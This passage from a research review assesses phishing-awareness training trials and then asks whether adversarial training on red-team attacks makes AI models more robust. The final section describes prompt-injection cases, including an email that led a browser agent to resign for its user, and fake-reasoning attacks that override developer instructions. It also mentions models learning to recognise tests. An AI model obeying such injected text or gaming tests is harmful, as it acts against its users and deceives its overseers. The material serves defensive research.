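The simple average difference between trained and untrained staff was 1.7 points. Ho and colleagues present this as the model's estimated effect in different units, but it implies an odds ratio of about 0.86, which is just outside the model's confidence interval.

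The two figures probably disagree mainly because the model adjusts for earlier failures. If training prevents someone from clicking in March, that person enters April with fewer past failures. The model then attributes part of their lower risk in April to their better record instead of to the training, which makes the training look less effective. The model also adjusts for differences in month and track, which the simple average does not. It excludes the first month, when nobody had yet received training, but this can't explain the disagreement, because including a month with no effect would make the simple difference smaller.

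Either way, the benefit is small. Out of 1,000 phishing emails, trained staff would click on 11 to 17 fewer than untrained staff. If the difference were 17 and employees decided independently, a criminal who emailed ten untrained employees would get at least one click 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for ten trained employees.

These averages include people in the training groups who had never seen a training page, because the page appears only after a click. Over the eight months, 9,049 people, about 57 percent of those groups, saw a page at least once. At the start of the second month, only about a tenth had seen one. If the share rose steadily, it averaged about 30 percent over the months in which training could have had an effect. If the pages had no effect on people who hadn't seen them, they would have lowered the click rate among those who had by roughly 4 to 6 points.

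That estimate is rough, but it suggests that training people right after they fail a test helps more than the average implies. The hospital still gets only the smaller average benefit, because embedded training can't help employees before their first failure, and hundreds of them passed the first seven tests and then failed the eighth.

### What staff did with the training pages

Ho and colleagues recorded how long people kept each training page open and whether they clicked the button at the end to confirm they had finished.

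| Group | Average click rate over ten lures | Sessions lasting 0 seconds | Median time | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.8% | | | |
| Generic static | 12.2% | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Generic interactive | 11.9% | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Contextual static | 12.0% | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Contextual interactive | 12.1% | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

People completed only 24 percent of all training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. Some sessions may have been recorded as lasting zero seconds because software blocked the script that the page used to measure time. People completed 23 percent of their first sessions and 24 percent of later ones, so they weren't tiring of the training.

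People paid the least attention to the generic interactive page, yet the group that received it had the lowest click rate. The differences between the four kinds of training are too small to rank them, but if the content reduced clicks, we would expect lower click rates in the groups that paid more attention to their pages.

One result does suggest that the training content helps. Within the interactive groups, people who had completed at least one session had 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test than people who hadn't (odds ratio 0.809, confidence interval 0.730 to 0.896). At a click rate of 12 percent, that is a reduction of about 2 percentage points.

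The hospital assigned people to the interactive groups at random, but they chose whether to finish the training. People who answer every question on a page they could close may also be more likely to check the sender's address before clicking. Ho and colleagues reply that such self-selection should also make people who finish the static pages look better. Those people instead had slightly higher odds of failing than people who hadn't finished, though the difference wasn't significant.

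This argument is reasonable but not decisive. To finish a static page, people only had to reach the button at the bottom, while the interactive page made them answer all the questions first, so those who finished it may have been more conscientious to begin with. Neither completing more interactive sessions nor spending more time on the page was associated with a significant further improvement, although one would expect both to help if people were learning from the content.

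Comparing the interactive groups with the static ones avoids self-selection, but it can't show whether completing a session helps, because only a small minority of the interactive groups had completed one at any given time. Even if completion cut their odds by 19 percent, the group average would barely change. A better test would randomly choose some of the people who fail and require them to finish a session.

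### Training everyone before the test

If embedded training falls short mainly because it reaches too few people, training everyone in advance should work better. Rozema and Davis tested this at their financial technology firm. One group of 6,023 employees had to watch lectures and pass a quiz. Another 6,026 did the same and then practised on sample phishing emails. A control group of 462 received no training until after the study. Everyone then received one simulated phishing email.

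The trained employees clicked slightly more often than the control group, 10.5 percent of the time compared with 9.8 percent. The difference was not significant (p = 0.450), and Rozema and Davis conclude that the training doesn't work.

The control group is too small to support such a strong conclusion. The firm needed most of its employees to complete their annual training for legal reasons, so it could assign only a few to the control group. The published rates give a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of training that runs from a click rate 2.1 percentage points lower to one 3.5 points higher. That range includes reductions of 1.1 and 1.7 points, like those at UC San Diego Health. If training cut the click rate by 1.7 points, a trial with this control group would detect a significant difference less than a quarter of the time. To detect it 80 percent of the time, the firm would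 have needed a control group of about 3,000.

The trial makes a large benefit unlikely. A before-and-after chart like Tóth and colleagues' might suggest that training halves the click rate. If it did, the trained employees would have clicked about 5 percent of the time, and even 462 people would have been enough to detect the difference.

Rozema and Davis also tested whether the effect of training depended on how hard the lure was to spot. They report a p-value of 0.014 for this interaction but describe it as not statistically significant, although it is well below the usual threshold of 0.05. Their prediction that interactive training would help most with easy lures failed. Both kinds of training seemed to increase clicks on easy lures and reduce them on hard ones. The effect on hard lures was better by 9.67 points for lectures and 9.09 points for lectures with exercises, presumably compared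 with easy lures.

The 9-point difference is the gap between training's effect on hard lures and its effect on easier ones, not the drop in clicks on hard lures. If the effect on medium lures was the same as on easy ones, the published averages imply that trained employees clicked about 4 points more often on easy lures and 5 points less often on hard ones. About 170 people in the control group would have received a hard lure, so 5 points corresponds to eight or nine clicks. Rozema and Davis also tested several other hypotheses, which makes one low p-value weaker evidence, and it is unclear how the raters decided which lures were hard. Still, hard lures are the ones most likely to matter in practice, so the experiment is worth repeating with a bigger control group.

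Caputo and colleagues' trial also had too few people to detect a small effect reliably. They found no significant difference in failures between trained and untrained staff, but if their five groups were equal in size, each had only about 270 people. At the hospital's click rates, a trial that size could reliably detect a difference of 6 or 7 percentage points between the control group and everyone else, but not a difference of 1 or 2 points.

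### A reminder instead of a lesson

Failing a phishing test offers employees a lesson, but it also reminds them that phishing exists and may make them worry about what their manager will think. Lain and colleagues tried to separate these effects in a 2021 trial at a Swiss company, described in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*. They randomly divided the participants into nine groups and sent everyone the same three simulated phishing emails.

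In this trial, failing meant submitting login details, not just clicking. Some groups saw a training page as soon as they failed. Others got an email the next morning that directed them to the same page. A third treatment was a deterrent email, copied to the employee's manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group wasn't told that the phishing email had been a test.

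The table covers only people who failed at least once. The comparison is fair because all the groups were treated the same until after their first failure.

| What followed a failure | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Deterrent email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page and deterrent email | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |
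| Training the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |

People who saw the training page immediately did significantly better than the control group. Most of the improvement came from people who failed every test; there were ten in the control group and one in the training group. But training didn't significantly reduce the number of links people clicked.

People who received the deterrent email, which contained no advice on spotting phishing, clicked on significantly fewer links than people who saw the training page, and were no more likely to submit their login details again. Adding the page to the email had no measurable further benefit. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people to be careful, not by teaching them anything.

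Interviews with 25 participants support this. Almost all who had seen the training page remembered it, but almost none had read it. Some had no time, and others closed it as soon as they realised they had failed a test. One person who read it already knew all the rules on it, and had still fallen for all three emails. Many said they found the regular reminders useful. Only about an eighth of the people invited agreed to an interview, and the rest may have had a lower opinion of the exercise.

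The trial did not test a reminder on its own, because the deterrent email also threatened people with extra work and told their manager what had happened. It may have worked through fear or embarrassment. With about 140 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference between training and the deterrent doesn't show that they are equally effective. The trial lasted only six weeks, so it can't show how long either effect would last.

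Lain and colleagues found no significant difference between training given immediately after a failed phishing test and training given the next day. This fits poorly with the theory of the teachable moment, which holds that people learn best right after a mistake. But the comparison didn't test timing alone, because supervisors had to make sure that people completed the delayed training within a week, whereas nobody had to read the page shown immediately.

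If phishing succeeds because people aren't paying attention, it might help to train their attention directly. Jensen and colleagues tested this in a 2017 field experiment with 355 university students and staff, summarised by Hydari and colleagues. They taught some participants mindfulness techniques, gave others further training in rules for spotting phishing, and left a control group untrained. Ten days later, they sent everyone a simulated phishing email requesting their university login. The mindfulness group was less likely to fall for it than either other group. The study was small and the follow-up short, but the result is what we would expect if employees know the rules and forget to apply them.

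### Warnings on the email itself

A warning on a suspicious email can remind people to be careful before they click instead of afterwards. Lain and colleagues tested such warnings in *Phishing in Organizations*. They randomly split participants into three groups of almost equal size, each of which received about 39,000 simulated emails.

| Warning on the email | Clicks | Approximate click rate | Logins submitted or macros enabled |
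|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% | 2,994 |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% | 998 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% | 893 |

The short warning said only that the email looked suspicious, and it cut clicks by 64 percent. The detailed one also listed reasons, such as a sender's name that didn't match the address, and cut clicks by 67 percent, which wasn't significantly better. Training at UC San Diego Health reduced the click rate by 8 to 12 percent in relative terms. The two organisations used different lures, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

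Warnings would probably be less effective in ordinary use than in the experiment. The company put them only on the simulated phishing emails, not on real messages that its filter classed as suspicious, so employees could learn that a warning always meant phishing, or even that it always meant a test. A real filter would also put warnings on some harmless emails, and people might start to ignore the warnings.

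A real filter would also miss some phishing emails. If it recognised half of those that reached an inbox, and people responded to its warnings as they did in the trial, the click rate would fall from 10.1 to about 6.9 percent. That is still a reduction of about a third, and it wouldn't require training people after they fail a test.

### Replies in defence of training

Defenders of training can object that clicks are the wrong outcome, and that it matters more whether people give away a password or report the email. Ho and colleagues accept that counting submitted passwords might have produced different results, and they did not study whether training makes people report phishing sooner.

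*Content, Nudges and Incentives* gives this objection some support. The training it tested reduced the number of people who repeatedly submitted their login details but had no significant effect on clicks, so a trial that recorded only clicks would have missed the benefit.

The evidence on reporting is less encouraging. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 9.7 percent of trained employees and 8.9 percent of the control group reported the email. The difference was not significant (p = 0.417), although the control group was small, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit here too. Reports doubled at Hillman and colleagues' institution, but there was no control group for comparison.

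Another reply is that most of these trials tested voluntary training, and people who close a page after a few seconds haven't really been trained. Lain and colleagues found in *Phishing in Organizations* that the training page made matters worse, but they note that they did not test compulsory training. Tóth and colleagues designed their study partly to fill this gap, and they attribute their better results to making the course compulsory, but they had no control group and so can't show that this was the reason.

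Studies of compulsory training have mostly found no benefit, but the evidence is weak. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, people who had to take training after a second failure did no better than similar people who didn't, but only about 20 people had to take it. Rozema and Davis's trial of compulsory training rules out only a large benefit. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken the hospital's compulsory annual course and how often they clicked. If the course helped and its effect wore off over the year, people who had just taken it should have clicked less.

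Ho and colleagues also cite a study by Gordon and colleagues of employees at a US healthcare system who had failed at least five tests in two years. After intensive compulsory training, these employees still failed more often than other staff. That comparison doesn't show whether the training helped, because they were much worse to begin with and might have improved without catching up.

Even if compulsory training reduced later clicks, the result would be hard to interpret. An employee who has to finish a course before returning to work has a reason to avoid failing again, whether or not the course teaches them anything. The deterrent email contained the same threat. To separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the teaching, a trial would need a group that had to complete an equally tedious course on an unrelated subject.

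Even the control groups had some training. Staff at UC San Diego Health took a security course every year, and the Swiss company had run phishing exercises for years. These trials therefore measure what a training page adds in an organisation that already trains its staff. A programme could bring a larger benefit in its first few months at an organisation that has never had one, so part of the fall that Tóth and colleagues observed may be real.

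The control groups also received the simulated emails. If the tests make people more careful without a training page, both groups benefit, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. A trial could measure it by leaving a random group of employees untested until the final month, then sending everyone the same email. If the untested group clicked more than the control group, the tests alone would be reducing clicks, and an organisation could keep them and drop the training pages.

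## Habituation and backfire in repeated phishing tests

Organisations often run phishing tests every month or every few months, and the repetition could do harm in four ways. Staff may forget what they learned. They may tire of the exercise and stop paying attention to it. They may become overconfident, because they think the company will protect them or because failing a test has no consequences for them. They may also start to distrust genuine email.

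Trained staff who forget everything should click about as often as people who never had the training, so forgetting can't explain why they would click more often.

### How long the lessons last

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, followed a training programme at a German state surveying office with about 2,200 employees. Everyone had to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial that partly covered phishing. Volunteers looked at screenshots of 20 emails, half of them phishing, and judged whether each one was genuine. Separate groups took this test before the tutorial, immediately after it, and four, six and eight months later.

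In *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues report that employees spotted 62 percent of phishing emails before a tutorial, 80 percent straight after it and 71 percent four months later, so about half of the gain had gone by then. Trained employees did significantly better than the untrained group straight after the tutorial and at four months, but not at six or eight months. The six-month test had only 37 participants and could easily have missed a small remaining benefit, so some of the gain may have lasted beyond six months.

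After six months, Reinheimer and colleagues also tested four short reminders. Employees who watched a video or worked through interactive examples still did significantly better than the untrained group six months after that.

Berens and colleagues gave students an online version of the course, with exercises they had to pass before moving on. The students spotted 63 percent of phishing emails before the course, 90 percent straight after it and 85 percent five months later. But only 16 of the 46 people who started provided usable results. Those 16 saw the same screenshots in all three tests, so practice may have raised their later scores.

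The students forgot some lessons much faster than others. After five months, they still recognised every link that led to an unrelated address. For addresses that differed from the real one by a letter or two, the detection rate rose from 46 to 71 percent after the course, then fell to 42 percent. An average score can therefore look good even when people have lost everything they gained from training on one type of attack.

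These tests asked people to look for phishing, which people don't normally do at work. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain and colleagues suggest that alertness fades after a failed test, and that this may explain why some trials found no benefit. In their own trial, emails went out a few weeks apart, and people who saw the training page repeated their mistake less often. Caputo and colleagues spread three emails over about seven months and found no significant difference.

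That pattern could have many other causes, since the trials used different lures and training pages. Lain and colleagues may already have the data to test the idea. For *Phishing in Organizations*, they sent each person eight emails at random intervals, so they could check whether trained people did better when the next email arrived soon after a failure.

### Whether people tire of the exercise

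Ho and colleagues found that staff at UC San Diego Health completed 24 percent of their 6,283 repeat training sessions, compared with 23 percent of first sessions, so there was no sign of fatigue. But only people who failed more than once had a repeat session. If those people were more willing to finish a page from the start, their interest could have dropped without pulling the repeat completion rate below the rate for first sessions. Comparing each person's first and second sessions would solve this. Still, fatigue can't be the main reason for the low completion rate, because more than three quarters of people didn't finish even their first page.

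People might also get tired of reporting suspicious emails. Reporting at the company in *Phishing in Organizations* didn't decline, and it rose when two new simulated emails went out near the end of the study. But 90 percent of the people who reported anything did so six times or fewer, so new reporters may have been replacing others who had lost interest.

Lain and colleagues also tested whether feedback keeps people reporting. Half the participants could get a message confirming that they had correctly reported a phishing email, and those who got one later reported more. But the researchers moved people who had reported only harmless emails into the comparison group, even if they had been eligible for the message. People who report many emails are more likely to report at least one phishing email, so this sorting would make feedback look effective even if it did nothing.

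In the interviews in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, some employees wanted more tests, while others felt that they already had too many appointments and courses. The consequences of failing a test also seem to matter. CREST, a British centre for security research, describes a laboratory experiment in which people who failed a simulated phishing test either got a brief message, had to take a course or lost some of their payment. All three improved behaviour compared with a control group. Unlike the message, the compulsory course and the lost payment also seemed to make people more anxious and struck participants as relatively unfair.

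### A trial in which training increased failures

*Phishing in Organizations* is the best-known evidence that embedded training can backfire. Lain and colleagues randomly assigned half of the 14,733 participants to see a training page whenever they submitted login details or enabled macros, and the other half to see none. Each group received about 59,000 simulated emails over 15 months.

| | Training page | No training page |
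|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,593 | 3,087 |
| Approximate click rate | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Dangerous actions | 2,730 | 2,155 |
| People who clicked at least twice | 801 | 647 |

The training group clicked 16 percent more often and took 27 percent more dangerous actions. For every 1,000 emails, that is about nine extra clicks and ten extra dangerous actions. Because dangerous actions rose by a larger percentage than clicks, people in the training group must also have been more likely to take a dangerous action after clicking.

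Chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference. It also can't result from keen or careless people choosing to be trained, because the comparison includes everyone in each group, whether or not they failed a test or read the page.

But the page may not have caused the whole difference. People saw it only after their first dangerous action, so it could hardly affect how many people took one, and that number should have been about the same in each group. The published test statistic implies that roughly 530 people in the training group and 360 in the control group took a dangerous action more than once. Given the totals, at most about 1,790 people in the control group ever took one, compared with at least 1,950 in the training group.

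Random assignment should rarely produce a gap that large. At least a quarter of the extra dangerous actions come from this gap and happened before the people involved had seen a training page. The remaining evidence still suggests that the page did harm, but less than the totals imply.

### The false-security explanation

Lain and colleagues suggest that the page of advice made people less careful because it gave them a false sense of security. An employee who types in a password and then sees a page from the IT department might conclude that the company has stopped a real attack and will stop the next one too.

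The evidence is a questionnaire offered to 1,000 randomly chosen participants after the trial. Among respondents who remembered the page, 43 percent said it had made them feel safe. Asked whether it had changed their attitude to suspicious emails, 40 percent chose the answer that they felt the company was protecting them from bad emails.

This is weak support because only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and most of them probably never saw the page. Only participants in the training group who took a dangerous action saw it, about one in eight of all participants. If the respondents were typical, about 20 of them had seen the page during the trial, and 43 percent of 20 is eight or nine people.

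The answers are also ambiguous, because someone can feel that the company is protecting them by running exercises without believing that it had blocked an attack. The page explained that the email was part of an awareness campaign. The questionnaire was anonymous, so it can't show whether the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked more afterwards.

The interviews in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* provide clearer evidence of the misunderstanding. One employee thought the page was a protective feature developed by IT. Lain and colleagues found another kind of overconfidence in some people, who thought that nearly all the phishing they received at work was a test and that failing had little consequence. One had been sure that both emails were bad and opened them anyway.

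But the training page in that trial reduced repeated failures, so some employees can misunderstand the page without the training backfiring overall. To test the explanation, a company could show a randomly chosen group a page stating in large letters that a real attack would have succeeded, then check whether they click less in later tests than people who see the usual page.

### People who completed several training pages

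Ho and colleagues found another apparent harm at UC San Diego Health. Among people assigned to static pages, which they only had to read, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds of failing a later test (odds ratio 1.185, 95 percent confidence interval 1.110 to 1.266). For someone with a 12 percent chance of clicking, one more completed page would correspond to a chance of about 13.9 percent.

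This result may reflect selection bias. An employee must fail three tests to complete three training pages, so employees who have completed many pages tend to be unusually prone to clicking. The researchers adjusted for the number of earlier failures, which removes part of this bias. But employees who had failed equally often still chose whether to finish each page, and those who readily press the button at the end of a page may also click on more phishing links.

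Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem but found no such pattern for interactive training, where the odds ratio was 0.934 and not statistically significant. They think the static content may therefore be part of the cause. But interactive sessions took more effort to finish, so the people who finished them probably differed from those who finished the static training.

The randomised comparison at the hospital is more reassuring, because both groups assigned to static pages clicked slightly less on average than the control group. Completing several pages might still harm a few people. To find out, the hospital would have to take people who had already completed several and randomly assign some of them to further pages.

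### What one click does to the next

In the university logs that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw a training page. They clicked on the next simulated email 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent after an email they hadn't clicked on.

People who click on one simulated phishing email can be more than twice as likely as others to click on the next, even if neither clicking nor the training that follows it has any effect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 employees always have a 30 percent chance of clicking, and the other 800 always have a 5 percent chance. The first email gets 60 clicks from the prone group and 40 from everyone else. On the second email, 18 of those 60 people and 2 of those 40 click again, which is 20 percent of the earlier clickers. Of the 900 who didn't click the first time, 80 click on the second email, or 8.9 percent.

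In these logs, clicking therefore both reveals who is susceptible and determines who gets trained. Hydari and colleagues tried several ways to separate the effect of a click from the differences between people.

| Method | Estimated change in the chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Adjust only for which email comes next | +11.6 points |
| Compare each employee with their own average | −8.8 points |
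| Adjust for past behaviour | +9.8 points |
| Adjust for lasting differences between employees | +1.4 points |
| Adjust for both | +7.1 points |

The negative figure is a statistical artefact. Someone who clicks on one email in ten has an average click rate of 10 percent, and the other nine emails, each counted as zero, are below that average. A click therefore seems to make the next click less likely. The size of this error is roughly one divided by the number of emails per person. Employees at the university received about ten each, so the error is about as large as the estimate.

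To adjust for past behaviour, the researchers gave each observation a weight:

$$w = \prod_k \frac{\Pr(\text{response}_k \mid \text{fixed facts})}{\Pr(\text{response}_k \mid \text{fixed facts and past behaviour})}$$

The response is whether the employee clicked on email $k$, and the fixed facts include their role and department. Suppose an employee has a 10 percent chance of clicking based on their job alone, but a 40 percent chance given their record. If they click, that email contributes a factor of 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If they don't, it contributes 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. The weights reduce the influence of clicks that the person's record made likely, so that past behaviour no longer predicts who clicks in the weighted data.

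To adjust for lasting differences between employees, Hydari and colleagues controlled for factors such as whether the employee had clicked on the first email, how many emails they had received and what kind of job they had. These factors only approximate how prone someone is to clicking, so the researchers treat 7.1 points as an upper limit on the effect of a click and 1.4 points as a cautious lower limit.

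The true effect may well be near the bottom of that range. Adjusting only for past behaviour lowered the estimate, so it is odd that adding this to the other adjustment raised the estimate from 1.4 to 7.1. The likely reason is that the combined model left out the term for each employee's tendency to click, because the software could not use that term with the weights. The model then probably counted some lasting differences between employees as effects of the click.

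The researchers also rely on the lower figure when they say that 85 to 90 percent of the apparent persistence may come from lasting differences between employees. If the upper figure is right, those differences and past behaviour together explain only about 40 percent.

### Similar emails and different training pages

A click had a larger estimated effect when the next email used the same kind of persuasion. Hydari and colleagues recorded which of five cues each email used: authority, urgency, money, curiosity or the appearance of coming from inside the university. They measured the similarity of two emails as the number of cues they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. For example, an email using authority and urgency and another using authority and curiosity would score one third.

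A click raised the chance of clicking next time by 4.1 points when the two emails shared no cues and by 11.1 points when their cues were identical. These figures come from the model that gave 7.1 points overall, so they may be too high for the same reason. Lasting differences between employees could also explain part of the pattern. An employee who handles payments may click on every email about money, without one click having any effect on the next.

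The design of the training page seemed to matter even more. With a basic page, the estimated effect of a click was 6.2 points. It fell to 1.3 points when the page discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, and to almost zero when the page also urged people to report phishing. Pointing out the clues in the email, a standard feature of embedded training, slightly increased the effect.

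This evidence alone doesn't justify redesigning a company's training. There were only 17 campaigns, and each had one email and one training page, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The pages that discussed emotions all followed emails that appealed to curiosity, and clicks on such emails led to fewer repeat clicks anyway. Randomly assigning two page designs to people who fell for the same email would show the effect of the page design much more clearly.

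People who spent between 20 and 290 seconds on the training page were also slightly more likely to click again than people who left within ten seconds or let the page time out. The estimated effects were 8.0 and 6.9 points. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly page without consequences emboldens people by teaching them that clicking is safe. But they didn't measure what anyone felt or believed, and the people who stayed to read may have differed from the others to begin with.

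### What the estimate assumes

The estimates are causal only if nothing outside the logs temporarily makes a person more likely to click on two emails in a row. A busy month would do so, as would a new job that involves opening invoices from strangers. The method also needs comparable people with both responses, so there can be no type of employee who always clicks or never does. Employees must also have made the recorded clicks themselves, because if security software opens every link sent to certain people, they will seem to click repeatedly.

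Even if all this holds, Hydari and colleagues estimate a different effect from the one in *Phishing in Organizations*. They compare clicking and then seeing a training page with not clicking at all, while *Phishing in Organizations* compares people who would see a page after a dangerous action with people who wouldn't. A page could be better than no page and still fail to undo some harmful effect of the click. The university results therefore don't independently confirm that training backfired at the company.

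After clicking, employees were also about 0.8 percentage points more likely to report the next email, which is a small benefit. Clicking and reporting can both rise because most people do neither.

### Distrust of genuine email

Even a small change in how people treat genuine emails could matter a great deal. Suppose an employee receives 500 genuine emails and one phishing email a month, and training lowers the chance of clicking on the phishing email by 1.7 points. This prevents about one click every five years. If the training also makes the employee wrongly ignore one more genuine email in every 1,000, they will miss one every two months, or about 30 for each click prevented. A stolen password may do more harm than 30 missed emails, but an organisation can't judge whether the training is worthwhile without knowing both how many clicks it prevents and how many genuine emails it causes employees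 to miss.

The screenshot tests showed no sign of growing distrust. In the study by Berens and colleagues, students correctly recognised 80 percent of genuine emails before the course, 91 percent straight after it and 94 percent five months later. At five months, they wrongly trusted 15 percent of phishing emails and wrongly suspected only 6 percent of genuine ones, which contradicts the researchers' description of a drift back towards excessive caution.

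Tests that ask people to judge screenshots of emails are too small to detect a change of one email in 1,000, and the participants have no deadline to meet or customer waiting for an answer. Reinheimer and colleagues also removed four people from their analysis because they had labelled every email as phishing. Those four may have been rushing through the test, but extreme distrust would produce the same answers.

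At the company in *Phishing in Organizations*, employees reported 3,531 harmless emails in 15 months, about one for every six people with a reporting button. These false reports are a measured but modest drawback. They don't show that the exercises caused distrust, because Lain and colleagues didn't compare how many the training and control groups each reported. The company recorded who reported what, so this comparison should be possible.

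None of these studies measured how often employees ignored genuine email at work. A company could measure this by comparing how often trained and untrained staff respond to a real but unusual message, such as an invitation to enrol in a new benefits scheme. Phishing tests also risk making employees distrust their employer. CREST warns that fear of punishment can cause resentment and discourage reporting, but its experiment measured anxiety and perceived fairness, not trust. The company that Lain and colleagues studied cancelled one simulated email, which imitated a fraudulent message from the chief executive, because it caused so much confusion.

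### How well the evidence supports each harm

Only *Phishing in Organizations* gives randomised evidence that a training page can increase failures at work, and the early gap between its groups makes the size of the effect uncertain. The other randomised field trials found a small benefit or no significant difference, so backfire is a risk of some programmes rather than the usual result. The evidence that the effect of training fades is also fairly good, because Reinheimer and colleagues mostly assigned people to the different test dates at random, but they studied a classroom tutorial.

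The claim that a click makes the next one more likely depends on statistical modelling, as does the link between static pages and later failures. Overconfidence is a plausible explanation for both, but nobody has shown that it caused the extra clicks. Widespread distrust of genuine email is still conjecture, and the limited evidence on fatigue is mostly against it.

An organisation can check its own programme for backfire without this modelling by showing a random half of the people who fail a bare error page, showing the rest the training, and comparing how often each group fails again. Dividing people only after their first failure also keeps earlier failures from being counted as an effect of the training.

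## Whether training AI models on red-team attacks makes them more robust

In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacks that have fooled it. It is the AI counterpart of embedded training for staff, which helped a little at UC San Diego Health and may have backfired at the company studied in *Phishing in Organizations*. But models learn so differently from people that neither result is much evidence of how adversarial training affects them.

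### The training loop

Take the email that made OpenAI's browser agent resign on its user's behalf. Turning an attack like that into training takes four steps:

1. The red team attacks the current model in many simulated tasks and keeps the attacks that work.
2. The developer decides what the model should have done. Here, it should have ignored the instructions in the email and written the out-of-office reply that the user wanted.
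3. The developer updates the model's weights to make that response more likely.
4. The red team attacks the updated model, and any attacks that still work go into the next round.

People or other models can write the attacks. OpenAI prioritizes the ones its agent currently fails on, and also imitates techniques it sees real attackers using.

The developer can teach the right response in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy a worked example. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a convenient way to get such examples for prompt injection. The developer runs the model on a task without the injected text, then trains it to do the same thing when the text is there. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Anthropic uses reinforcement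 learning on simulated web pages, rewarding Claude when it identifies hidden instructions and refuses to follow them.

Prompt injection is harder to train against than jailbreaks. A model can handle a jailbreak by refusing the harmful request, but an agent that finds an injection in an email has to ignore the injected instructions and still use the rest of the email to finish the user's task.

### What changes when the learner is a model

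Many staff at UC San Diego Health never saw a training page, and many others didn't finish theirs. When an AI model is trained on red-team attacks, every copy of it gets the full training. The effects don't fade with time, although later training for another purpose could weaken them.

A model could also learn only the wording of its training attacks, as NIST's staff may have learned to recognise one parcel notice, or it could learn to recognise tests. It could too often treat harmless material as an attack, like an employee who stops answering genuine email.

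### Twice as long to find a failure

One of the earliest and best-controlled studies is *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a classifier to read the next sentence of a story and block it if it described a character being injured. They attacked the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote attacks by hand, then GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks, and finally contractors used a tool that suggested words to swap. After each round, the researchers trained a new version on all the attacks found so far. They kept the number of training examples at 166,210 for every version by removing ordinary examples to make room for the attacks.

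Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. In a smaller experiment without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. For the main test with the tool, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a version of the classifier every day and did not reveal which one.

Attacks written against the final version of the model worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of its remaining weaknesses were ones that training had missed rather than caused.

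The gain was real, but the attackers used a kind of attack that the final classifier had trained on. When the researchers attacked it with different tricks, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. On ordinary stories, every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, so the test could not show whether training had made failures rarer in normal use.

### Prompt injection before and after

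OpenAI has since automated the loop on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that trains alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and finish their original task. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models, then trained GPT-5.6 on some of GPT-Red's attacks.

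The table compares attack success rates for earlier and later models, without extra safeguards in Anthropic's two tests.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Were the attacks new to the later model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker, 2025 | Sonnet 4.5: 13.8% | Opus 4.5: 8.0% | New combinations of known techniques |
| Anthropic's test with attacks from professional red-teamers, 2026 | Opus 4.5: 17.6% | Opus 5: 3.8% | Not stated |
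| Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% | Not stated |
| OpenAI's fake-reasoning attacks | GPT-5.1: 94.8% | GPT-5.6: 4.1% | New attacks of a familiar kind |

The second row comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, and the third from The Decoder. The attacks in the last row imitate the model's reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own. The attacker used a chat, not a web page, to try to override the developer's instructions.

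None of these comparisons has a control group. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in far more than its red-team training, and GPT-5.1 had already received substantial training against attacks, though not against a strong automated attacker. Opus 4.5 likewise differs from Sonnet 4.5 in more than its training against attacks. Attacks also succeeded 13.8 percent of the time against Sonnet 4, the model before Sonnet 4.5, on Anthropic's 2025 test, so newer models aren't always more resistant.

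Still, the largest falls are hard to explain without the training. A change in the mix of attacks can't account for them if both models faced the same test. Greater general ability probably can't either, because ability was a poor predictor of resistance in Gray Swan's 2025 contest.

A bigger doubt about Anthropic's 2026 figures is whether Opus 5 had already seen the attacks. Anthropic trains future models on a library of attacks that succeeded against current ones, and it doesn't say whether it kept the attacks in this test out of that library. If the library included some of them, part of the fall from 17.6 to 3.8 percent shows only that Opus 5 learned those examples.

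### Attacks the model has not seen

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on attacks withheld from its training. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each area of work, such as web search, and one whole area, coding by agents. The model's average resistance to the withheld attacks rose above 50 percent during training and reached 89 percent on the withheld set where it did best. Training on weaker attacks helped against stronger ones, but a substantial share still got through.

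In another test, GPT-Red developed new attacks against each model in scenarios from the large hijacking contest that CAISI described. It could revise its attacks based on the results. Its success rate fell with each new OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4 percent for GPT-5.6.

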